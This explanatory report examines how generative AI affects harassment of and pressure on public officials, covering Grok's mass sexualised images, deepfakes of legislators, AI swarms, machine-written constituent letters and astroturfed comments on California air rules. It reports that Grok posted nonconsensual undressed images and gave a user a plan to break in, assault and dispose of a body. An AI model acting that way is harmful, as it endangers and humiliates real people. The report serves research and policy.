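A more sensitive setting catches more campaigns but also flags more real people. When the software caught 80 per cent of the channels in the campaign that was hardest to detect, it also flagged 17 per cent of the genuine ones. It wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran but only 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested the software on war news, not harassment, but false alarms could be just as common with abuse, because real people angry about the same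 vote also tend to say similar things. A legislator's office that relied on such software might dismiss genuine critics as machines.

AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, could run a campaign as well as write its messages. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, work toward shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's responses. Swarms can operate across platforms, and a single operator could run thousands of these personas. The researchers predict that swarms could subject politicians to relentless, tailored abuse that looks spontaneous, and that some targets may leave public life before anyone can distinguish the campaign from real criticism. They describe these harms as conditional and give no example of a swarm attacking an official.

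More than a year later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) still found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Researchers have found simpler uses of AI, such as networks of automated accounts that post text from language models. One state-backed campaign also produced more articles after it adopted AI, with no detected loss of credibility.

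Earlier online propaganda often had little measurable effect. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its material, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. These findings offer only limited reassurance about harassment, because a harasser needs to reach only one official rather than persuade a large public.

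The 2026 paper predicts that teams of people using AI will become a problem before fully autonomous swarms do. The people would supply local knowledge, credibility and judgement, and the AI would produce posts in bulk, translate them and vary their wording. Such teams have to give instructions and may have to pay people, so police and journalists could expose them even if the posts themselves showed no sign of coordination.

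## Do AI-made images, video and voices make the abuse worse?

AI has probably made the sexual abuse of women in office worse, because anyone with an ordinary photograph can now produce a fake nude. Researchers have found sexual fakes of legislators in the United States and across the European Union, nearly all of them women. There is less evidence on threats, and it consists mostly of individual cases, few of which involve officials. Nobody has shown that AI has increased the total amount of abuse officials receive.

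AI-made images, video and voices could make the abuse worse in four ways. Officials might receive more of it, or it might reach officials whom harassers used to ignore. Each item might do more harm, or threats might become more credible, meaning that the target or the police have better reason to believe the sender will act. One of these can happen without the others. For instance, fake nudes that are easy to make could subject hundreds more officials to abuse without putting any of them in more physical danger.

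### More abuse

The largest measured burst of AI-made sexual images came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account on X that answers users' requests. Users could ask it to remove a woman's clothes in a photograph on X or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in public.

Requests to Grok for images surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account between that day and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

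The most widely quoted estimate is that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, based this estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It used AI to help classify them and found that 12,995, or 65 per cent, were sexualised. It then applied this share to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

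With a sample that large, chance could shift the share by less than one percentage point, but the definition matters far more. The nonprofit counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not consider whether the person had consented, so its count would include Musk's own bikini picture.

Conger and colleagues produced a lower figure, 1.8 million, by counting only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a third analysis, supports their figure. It reports that 53 per cent of the images it examined contained people in minimal attire and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women.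 Multiplying the two gives about 43 per cent, close to the 41 per cent that Conger and colleagues found.

| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
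| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later the company barred everyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

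Sweden's deputy prime minister and Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, were among the people depicted, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. But the estimates do not separate officials from the influencers, actresses and ordinary users also depicted, so they do not show how many of the images were of people who make or enforce laws. The episode is still strong evidence that an easy-to-use public tool can multiply sexual images of women.

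The main international survey on AI-assisted abuse, reported in *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), was not aimed at legislators. The study, done for UN Women, analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries, mainly journalists, activists, human rights defenders and writers. Of the 558 who answered a question about AI, 23.8 per cent said that online violence against them had involved it. UN Women and its partners recruited participants through professional networks, and the researchers warn that the results cannot be generalised.

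The question included the phrase "to the best of your knowledge", and the recipient of an abusive message often cannot tell whether a machine wrote it. Fake images are somewhat easier to recognise, and far fewer women reported them. In a second brief also titled *Tipping point*, Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) report that 6 per cent were targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images, a category that includes fakes made without AI. Most of the women who reported AI-assisted violence therefore probably meant something else, such as automated accounts or machine-written messages, but the published results do not show what.

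The survey also repeated questions that women journalists had answered in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, which allows a rough comparison over time. In 2020, 73 per cent reported online violence in the course of their work, compared with 75 per cent in 2025, a difference that is not statistically significant. Generative AI has evidently not caused a large increase in the share of women journalists who face abuse, at least among those the survey reached. They could still be receiving much more of it, since a journalist would answer yes whether she got one abusive message or a thousand.

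### More targets

In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for sexual deepfakes of members of Congress, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. It built a search engine that looked for each member by name, abbreviation and nickname, and found 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. Nearly one in six congresswomen appeared in the results, compared with one of the 386 men.

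The heading of the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* refers to "tens of thousands of pieces" of abuse, but its figure of 35,000 counts mentions of 26 members, and one video can produce many mentions if several pages list it. Figures for another collection suggest that the number of separate fakes was much smaller. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. At that rate, 26 people would appear in roughly 300 videos. Members of Congress may attract more than the average, and still images would add to the total, but probably not enough to reach 35,000.

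The number of members who appeared is more informative than the number of mentions. Party and home state made no difference to who appeared, but younger members were more likely to be targets. The American Sunlight Project calculated that women were 70 times as likely as men to appear. Only one man appeared, so finding one more would have cut the ratio to about 35, still a large gap.

The researchers told every affected office what they had found but did not publish the names, to avoid encouraging searches. Soon afterwards, most of the material about most of the members disappeared from the sites. The researchers could not explain the removals and said the timing might be a coincidence. Some search results remained on Google after the content had gone.

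In a newer and larger count, *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to sexual deepfakes, or about one in 14 women and one in 500 men. After Shultz adjusted for age, migration background, prominence, political leaning and national law, women were still 33 times as likely as men to be affected.

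The European count includes members "associated with" sexual deepfakes as well as those depicted in them. Shultz describes "gateways", pages that combine a legislator's biography and ordinary photographs with direct links to nudification apps. A visitor can make a fake in a few clicks and keep it on a private device, where no search will find it. The count may therefore include some legislators who aren't depicted in any fake and miss others whose fakes have never appeared online.

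Counts of publicised incidents give a very different impression. Cybernews, a technology news site, counted 156 deepfake incidents involving serving US officials over two years, according to TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most-deepfaked US politicians*. These included scams as well as attacks on officials' reputations. Tampa Free Press' *The Digital Double* adds that 90 of the incidents involved President Trump and that only 23 of the 602 officials had been targeted. Only about seven House members (1.6 per cent) appeared in the data.

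The American Sunlight Project's search found 26 members of Congress who had been targeted, more than the 23 officials of every kind in the Cybernews count. At least for women, this is evidence against Tampa Free Press's conclusion that politicians who are not household names are unlikely to be targets. A database of incidents includes only cases that someone has made public, and an official who discovers a sexual fake has good reason to keep quiet about it.

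Neither search of deepfake sites shows that the number of targets has grown, because nobody ran the same search before nudification tools became common. Comparing the American and European results can't show growth either, since the researchers used different methods on different legislatures. The main reason to think the number has grown is how the tools work. Shultz points out that a single official portrait is enough to make a convincing fake, and publishing one is a routine part of holding office. A backbencher who rarely appears on screen is therefore now as easy to fake as a celebrity. Shultz still found more exposure among legislators with more visible positions.

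A future search could also find fewer fakes even if people were making more. Shultz writes that the people who make this material became harder to observe after several large sites, including Mr. Deepfakes, closed.

### More harm per item

Accounts from victims suggest that realistic images can be more distressing than words. Caitlin Roper, who works for the Australian activist group Collective Shout, had faced online hostility for years when people began posting violent pictures of her in 2025. One showed her hanging from a noose and another showed her on fire. In some, she was wearing a blue floral dress that she owns. She told the New York Times that she found the threats traumatising (Hsu, 2025, *A.I. Is Making Death Threats Way More Realistic*).

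The dress shows how AI can make abuse feel personal. A harasser might once have needed research and editing skill to put a target's own clothes into a scene of her death, but an image generator can copy them from a photograph. Roper's experience is only one case, though, and it has no direct comparison, so an equally detailed written threat might have frightened her just as much.

The UN Women survey found serious harm but did not separate AI-assisted abuse from other kinds. About 24 per cent of the women said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to online violence, and 13 per cent reported post-traumatic stress disorder. The share of women journalists who connected online violence with an offline attack, abuse or harassment rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to 42 per cent in 2025. The share who censored themselves on social media rose from 30 to 45 per cent.

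These increases are large and statistically significant, and they are consistent with abuse becoming more harmful while reaching about the same share of people. AI is one possible reason, but the political climate also changed in many countries, and the two surveys used different samples of journalists. Posetti and colleagues could test the AI explanation by comparing, in their existing data, the women who reported AI-assisted violence with those who reported only other kinds. The result would need careful interpretation, because women who receive the most abuse of all kinds are also the most likely to have received some involving AI.

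Sexual images can do harm whether or not they are genuine. Susanna Gibson, a Democrat in Virginia, narrowly lost a legislative race after a Republican operative gave the Washington Post genuine recordings of her sexually explicit livestreams without her consent. She told The 19th, a news organisation that covers gender and politics, that young women later said they were afraid to run for office in case someone used intimate images against them. Generative AI extends this danger to women even if no such recordings of them exist.

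A fake can also do harm when nobody believes it. Colleagues may know that a picture is false, but the woman in it still has to live with knowing they have seen it. Nina Jankowicz, who founded the American Sunlight Project, discovered sexual deepfakes of herself through a Google alert in 2023. She said such videos spread beyond the victim's control even if the victim makes a copyright claim against the original poster. Their persistence is a reason to expect a sexual fake to do more lasting harm than an insult, although nobody has measured the difference among officials.

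### More credible threats

AI can make a threat more frightening without making it more credible. A realistic AI-generated picture of an official's death shows that the sender can use an image generator, but it is weak evidence that the sender owns a weapon, knows where the official lives or intends to act.

People can also make realistic threats without generative AI. In 2023 someone sent a Florida judge a video in which a character who looked and walked like her was hacked and shot to death. The sender had probably made it with the character editor in *Grand Theft Auto 5*. Judges are not among the officials considered here, but they face some of the same dangers. Making the video must have taken patience and some skill, which newer tools make unnecessary. Hsu reports that the New York Times used OpenAI's video app Sora to produce scenes of a gunman in a bloody classroom and a hooded man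 stalking a girl. Grok readily added a bullet wound to a photograph of a real person.

Practical help with an attack could increase the danger more than any image. A Minneapolis lawyer said in July 2025 that Grok had given an anonymous user detailed instructions for breaking into his house, sexually assaulting him and disposing of his body. The user may not have intended to do any of this, but police have more reason to worry about a threat that includes a workable plan for entering the target's home than about a gruesome picture.

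Synthetic media can also provoke an emergency response. Hsu reports that a high school locked down in spring 2025 because of a deepfake video in which one of its students appeared to be armed. This resembles swatting, because false evidence of violence makes the authorities act against innocent people. A swatter who sent the police a convincing video of a hostage in a legislator's house might get a stronger response than one who only telephoned.

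Voice cloning adds little to swatting, because the dispatcher who answers an emergency call has usually never met the official and wouldn't recognize the official's voice. Any synthetic voice can disguise the caller, and software that speaks can place many calls without a person on the line. A cloned voice would be more useful in a call to someone who knows the voice, such as a call to an official that imitates their child pleading for help. Scammers already use AI to imitate real people, and a harasser could use the same technique to frighten a family.

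For election officials, the best figures measure worry about AI rather than experience of it. In a 2026 Brennan Center survey, 63 per cent were concerned that AI would make their job "more difficult or dangerous". That wording covers both an official who expects a flood of machine-written records requests and one who expects a fake video of their own murder. More respondents, 74 per cent, were concerned about false information online. These officials were not simply hostile to AI, since 16 per cent used it in their own work, twice the share in 2025.

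The respondents' reports of actual threats suggest that AI has played a limited role so far. Most of those who had been threatened had received at least one threat in person, and only about 5 per cent of all respondents had received threats solely by telephone, post, email or other remote means. AI could be the reason an official was threatened at all only within that 5 per cent, though it might have made matters worse for some of the others.

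### Whether AI adds abuse or replaces it

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overestimated the effect of generative AI on elections. Meta reported that AI-made content accounted for less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms around the 2024 elections. In India, a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages found fewer than two dozen with AI-generated content. Simon and Altay attribute these low numbers to the fact that false stories were already easy to make without AI. A photograph with a misleading caption works well enough for people who want to believe it, and a more realistic fake still has to compete for their attention.

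They briefly extend the argument to harassment. In their view, people who use deepfakes to harass women, minorities or political opponents would have found another way, because "racists and misogynists have always found ways to harm others". They also warn that concern about AI can distract from more pressing problems, such as the intimidation of election officials and attacks on politicians.

This reasoning applies well to written threats. A sentence naming the street where an official lives has always been easy to write and frightening to read, so a language model can do little to improve it. The reasoning applies less well to sexual images, because the low numbers for elections concern content meant to persuade voters, and a sexual fake can humiliate its target without persuading anyone. One of the studies Simon and Altay cite, by the Alan Turing Institute, found that AI had no meaningful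 effect on the results of British and European elections but that people had used it to incite hatred against political figures.

The Grok episode is also hard to explain by motives alone, because misogyny on X did not grow enough in nine days to account for a fourteenfold surge in images. Many of the people who asked Grok to undress a stranger would presumably not have learned photo-editing software to do it, and the number of images dropped when X began to charge for the feature. Some sexual abuse therefore depends on how easy it is to commit. But the surge doesn't show how much the technology itself contributed, because Grok could already edit images before Musk's post. Publicity brought in many of the new users, and some of them were probably altering pictures of themselves or of consenting friends.

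### A comparison that would settle the question

To settle the question, researchers would need to count all the abuse that the same officials receive when abusers have easy access to an AI tool and when they don't. Counting only AI-made items can't show whether they add to older kinds of abuse or replace them. Researchers could choose a few hundred officials at random, record the abuse they receive on X and elsewhere, and compare the weeks before and after a feature like Grok's image editing becomes popular. The invented figures below illustrate this comparison.

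| Abusive items per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On X, made with AI | 0 | 400 |
| On X, made without AI | 1,000 | 900 |
| On other platforms | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Abuse on the other platforms rises by 10 per cent, perhaps because of a controversial vote. Without the new feature, abuse on X would presumably have risen by the same proportion, to 1,100 items. It rises to 1,300, so the feature has added 200. The other 200 AI-made items have replaced abuse that people would have sent in a different form. If the total on X had risen only to 1,100, Simon and Altay would be right that harassers had just changed their methods.

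The comparison would understate the effect if people copied Grok's images to other platforms, because the copies would raise the baseline. Researchers would also need to see messages before a platform or an official's staff deleted them.

Researchers could measure harm in the same group of officials. They could pair similarly worded threats, one with a synthetic image and one without, and ask recipients soon after each threat arrived whether they had lost sleep, called the police or cancelled a public event because of it. To test credibility, police forces could record which threats contained synthetic media and compare how many senders in each group later approached the target or turned out to have a weapon. The U.S. Capitol Police opened almost 15,000 cases in 2025, so even a fairly small share with AI-made material would allow a useful comparison.

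Abuse on X is hard to count because researchers have trouble getting the data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, from researching nonconsensual sexual images made with AI. Musk had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it collected data from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by asking officials to share the messages sent directly to them, but they would still miss fakes that circulate among strangers, which an official may not discover for months.

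## Can machine-written messages distort what officials hear from the public?

Messages that threaten nobody can still mislead an official about what the public wants. In a 2020 experiment, American state legislators answered AI-written letters almost as often as letters written by students, which suggests that their offices had trouble telling the two apart. It is less clear whether machine-written messages have ever changed a law or rule. The best-known suspected case is a campaign over a 2025 vote on gas heaters in Southern California, but the firm behind the campaign denies using AI.

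### Why volume matters

Politicians can learn from letters how strongly people feel about a bill, which most polls don't measure. A poll usually counts someone who barely cares the same as someone who cares deeply, but only the second person is likely to write. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University argue in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that politicians have long treated the effort of writing as a sign of which issues matter to people. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, likewise says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public comment depends on "some friction, some effort". If AI removes that effort, a thousand letters may reflect only what one organiser could afford to send.

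A flood of messages also uses up staff time. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) points out that voters have many tools for writing to legislators, but offices lack similar tools for writing back. At one minute each, 20,000 emails would take an aide more than eight working weeks. An aide who skims them could easily miss the fifty from residents describing a problem nobody had thought of.

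Officials who know about fake letters may also start to ignore real ones. Dylan Plummer, a campaigner at the environmental group Sierra Club, told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study indirect effects like this on political attitudes and behaviour.

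### The experiment with state legislators

Kreps and Kriner had undergraduate assistants write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between student-written and machine-written letters.

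The researchers compared reply rates, assuming that a busy office would not answer an obviously robotic message. Legislators replied to the AI letters less often, but the overall gap was only about two percentage points. Reply rates were nearly equal on gun control and health care. On education, the AI letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though this could have been chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four points lower.

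The students were also posing as constituents, so the experiment shows only that GPT-3 could impersonate a voter nearly as well as a student could. A real constituent might mention a local school or an earlier meeting, which could make the letter easier to recognise as genuine.

A reply is also weak evidence of influence, because an office can answer everyone politely and change nothing. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) cites the experiment to support the claim that AI has already convinced policymakers that fake letters represent a consensus. Kreps and Kriner did not test this, and each legislator received four or five emails on average, far fewer than a mass email campaign would send.

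Some of the AI letters contained obvious mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who introduced herself as a single father. Kreps and Kriner advised staff to look for such errors and for letters without local details. They also thought a campaign would need people to check its letters, which would limit how many it could send. These protections have weakened since 2020. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, a second model can check the letters, and anyone with a list of names and addresses can have each letter mention the right town.

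AI-written comments on regulations are still easier to distinguish from human ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked language models how proposed US federal rules should change and compared the answers with real public comments. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the AI feedback matched points that people had made. The models' criticisms were less specific and included fewer citations and less personal experience. But the researchers were testing whether models could represent the public, not whether they could fool an official. A campaign can give the model the missing facts, and a letter to a legislator needs only a few facts.

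### The South Coast air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the rules set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30 per cent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives.

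Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but the district received more than 20,000 opposing the rules. The board rejected the rules on 6 June 2025 by seven votes to five.

GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026, traced the comments to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." Public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

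Some of the messages looked suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, although an advocacy service might also send genuine supporters' messages that way. CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If that is true, a response from about 4 per cent of them would have produced 20,000 real messages.

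The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the supposed senders, though Planning Magazine puts the number at roughly 175. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three knew nothing about the one in their name.

These replies can't show what share of the 20,000 comments was fake. Three out of five is 60 per cent, but even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. They were not a random sample, because they chose to answer. Someone angry about the misuse of their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent a letter and forgot about it, and an invented person cannot reply at all. If we accept the five answers and assume nothing about the other 167 people, the unauthorised share of the 172 messages could be anywhere from 2 to 99 per cent.

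Other accounts made the result sound firmer. Three of the people contacted had been unaware of the messages, but a coalition of local governments told California legislators that "many" had been, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI and public comment.

The district's check also tested whether people had consented, not whether AI was used. These are separate questions, because a resident can approve a letter that a chatbot wrote, and a campaign can put people's names on a human-written letter without asking them. Clevinger has denied to the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, although he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline on GovTech's reprint.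 Plummer doubts the denial and wants a formal investigation. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked the state attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink said they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored article promoting the campaign. The board faced plenty of other pressure. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and the local US attorney, a Trump appointee, had threatened a legal challenge. In Riverside County's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025), Perez, who voted no, cited the cost to homeowners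 and small businesses. He could have reached that view with or without the emails. Two of the seven opponents would have had to change sides to reverse the result, and nobody has shown that the emails persuaded that many.

There is better evidence of unauthorised names in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering similar rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not sent the letters that bore their names. One said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company sent at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. The company uses AI, but a person could have typed that many letters in a few days. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year.

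In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered a similar problem when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline. The constituents named as senders did not know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick was also involved in that campaign, according to Takemura.

### Template emails from real people

Fight Chat Control is a website that helps Europeans email members of the European Parliament to oppose laws on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material. It lists each member's position and provides email addresses and a template that users can edit. In July 2026 the parliament voted on reinstating an expired interim scanning law. In *EU Presidency led initiative to revive Chat Control 1.0*, a thread on a privacy forum, anon76815711 (2026) urged people to use the site but to write their own text if they could. The poster had sent one long email to all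 96 German members.

This is ordinary petitioning, because real people choose to send the messages, but the total number of emails can overstate how many people took part. If a thousand Germans did what the poster did, the parliament would receive 96,000 emails. Each member would correctly see a thousand senders, but anyone who added up the inboxes would count each sender 96 times.

The campaign did not stop the law. Members first approved an urgent procedure by 331 votes to 304. By the poster's count, 314 then voted against the law itself and 276 for it, but rejection required an absolute majority of all members. The law was therefore restored until 2028. A separate, longer-term bill was still moving through the EU institutions.

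The poster believed the emails had swayed a noticeable number of members. The figures are weak evidence for this, because the two votes were on different questions and 112 members missed the second. Support fell by 55 votes but opposition grew by only ten, so many of the earlier supporters may have been absent.

Repeated wording helped expose fake comments in the 2017 US net neutrality proceeding, but software that looks for repeated wording would also flag messages that real people sent using Fight Chat Control's templates.

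### Defences and what they cost

The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. A test that only a human can pass would stop simple bots, but it would not show that the person submitting the comment is the person named on it. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, suggested light checks such as asking for a ZIP code. This would be easy for residents, but a campaign that already has their addresses could also pass the check.

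Stronger identity checks would exclude more fake commenters but also more honest ones. California's open-meeting law for local government lets people comment without giving their name, as the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A tenant who criticises a landlord or an employee who criticises an employer may depend on this anonymity. An agency could verify people privately and publish their comments anonymously, but commenters would have to trust it to protect their details.

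Contacting a sample of the people named on the comments, as the South Coast district tried to do, bothers fewer people. The district's sample was large enough to be useful, but hardly anyone answered. Two hundred answers from a random sample would show the share of unauthorised comments to within about seven percentage points, if nearly everyone contacted replied. Phone calls or letters might work better than an unexpected email, which can look like a scam. Even a good sample would only provide an estimate of how many comments were fake, and would not identify the fake ones outside the sample.

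Detection software checks every message but can flag letters from innocent people. In their Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner cited accuracy close to 90 per cent. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 letters are machine-written and the software is right nine times out of ten about both kinds. It will flag 900 machine-written letters and 900 written by people. Some of the machine-written letters will also be from real people who used a chatbot because they have a disability or find formal writing difficult.

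Officials can also give more weight to arguments than to the number of people making them. American courts require federal agencies to respond to significant comments on proposed rules, and a good argument can be significant even if only one person makes it. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and could link about 18 per cent of them to an agency's response. When they grouped near-identical comments and counted each group once, the share linked to a response ranged from 27 to 87 per cent across agencies. A campaign therefore gains little by sending these agencies thousands of versions of the same point.

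This approach favours people who know how to write a detailed submission. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on US federal AI policy, excluded comments shorter than two pages because they were unlikely to contain much substance. That removed 10,452 comments, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. The filter made sense for a study of evidence, but if an agency used it, most of the comments it ignored would come from ordinary citizens. Machine-written comments could still pass, because a language model can stretch any comment to three pages.

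AI can also produce many distinct arguments. Objector, a British service, scans planning applications for possible grounds for objection and writes letters based on them. Its users may be real residents with valid points, but officials still have to consider each objection. According to Spangher and colleagues, at least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, so the software may influence which comments officials notice.

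Legislators cannot rely on arguments alone, since they also have good reason to ask how many voters care about a bill. Kreps and Kriner recommended district polls and more frequent town meetings, which are harder to fake than email. But a small office may not be able to afford regular polls, and town meetings favour people with free evenings.

California's governor signed SB 1159, Cabaldon's bill, on 30 September 2026, after final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). The law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law does not specify a number of messages.

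The ban applies only if the sender used AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the South Coast campaign, even if every name had been used without permission. Other laws on fraud or impersonation might have covered it. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own. The law also lets agencies use verification tools that AI developers must provide, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described those tools as checking audio, images and video, so they would not help with a written comment.

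Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, opposed the bill. They feared that officials would have to ask commenters whether they had used AI, and that an agency could dismiss a real person as a machine. The committee wrote in its analysis that the bill's effect was unclear, because no agency was treating AI systems as people. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, so agencies have probably not yet had a chance to use this one.

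## How could harassment change what a legislature passes?

Harassment can affect legislation well before a vote, by discouraging officials from sponsoring bills, taking up difficult subjects or running for office. Many American officials say abuse has made them less willing to do these things. Evidence that threats change recorded votes is much weaker. In December 2025 Indiana's state senate rejected President Trump's plan to redraw the state's congressional districts, even though many who voted no had received threats.

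### Bribes, threats and the decision to give in

Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, modelled politicians who want to be re-elected and face interest groups that can harass them. The politicians choose good policies in every situation the model allows when there are no such groups, but only in some situations when there are. An honest and able leader may therefore adopt a bad policy or delay a needed reform even without a bribe.

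Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, added bribes to the model. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials. In the model, a group offers an official a bribe worth b for doing it a favour and threatens a punishment worth p for refusing. Doing the favour also costs the official c, which can include a guilty conscience and the risk of getting caught. An official with a salary of w ends up with w + b − c after agreeing and w − p after refusing. The salary is on both sides of the comparison, so the official gives in if

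b ≥ c − p.

The bribe only has to make up the difference between what the official loses by giving in and the punishment for refusing. If the punishment is at least as bad as that loss, the group need not offer any money. Punishments in the model include smear campaigns and malicious lawsuits as well as violence.

The group pays the bribe only if the official agrees and punishes the official only if he or she refuses. Some officials always refuse, and the group cannot identify them in advance, so it has to weigh the cost of punishing them against the money it saves on bribes.

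The invented figures below show how this works. The cost of giving in is 10, half of all officials always refuse, and a bribe or punishment of size x costs the group x²/10. In the last row, punishments cost a quarter as much.

| What the group can use | Bribe | Threatened punishment | Smallest favour worth seeking | Value of office to the official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 10 | 0 | 10 | w |
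| Bribes and threats | 5 | 5 | 5 | w − 5 |
| Bribes and cheaper threats | 2 | 8 | 2 | w − 8 |

A group that would gain 4 from a favour stays out of politics in the first two rows and gets involved in the third. When threats are easier to make, groups therefore try to sway officials more often and rely less on money each time. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why special interests seem to spend so little compared with what they can gain. A fall in a group's spending would therefore not prove that it had lost influence.

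The last column matters for who seeks office. People in the model run only if office is worth at least as much to them as their private earnings, so when threats make office worth less, the most able candidates are the first to stay away. The model equates ability with earning power and ignores people who would serve at a loss. A higher salary would attract better candidates, but they would still be less able than those the same salary would attract without threats.

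Generative AI makes only some punishments easier to inflict. It can produce a fake nude for almost no money, but it doesn't make it easier to burn down a legislator's house. The model also assumes that officials believe the threats, so ten thousand machine-written messages that nobody takes seriously would add little to p.

The punishment must also depend on what the official decides, and ordinary abuse often does not. One legislator with moderate views on abortion told Ramachandran and colleagues about death threats from people who want to abolish abortion and other threats from people who want to legalise marijuana. If an official will suffer p whatever they decide, p is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving b ≥ c. Such abuse gives the official no reason to vote differently but still makes the job worse, so it should affect who serves more than how they vote.

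### Bills that nobody introduces

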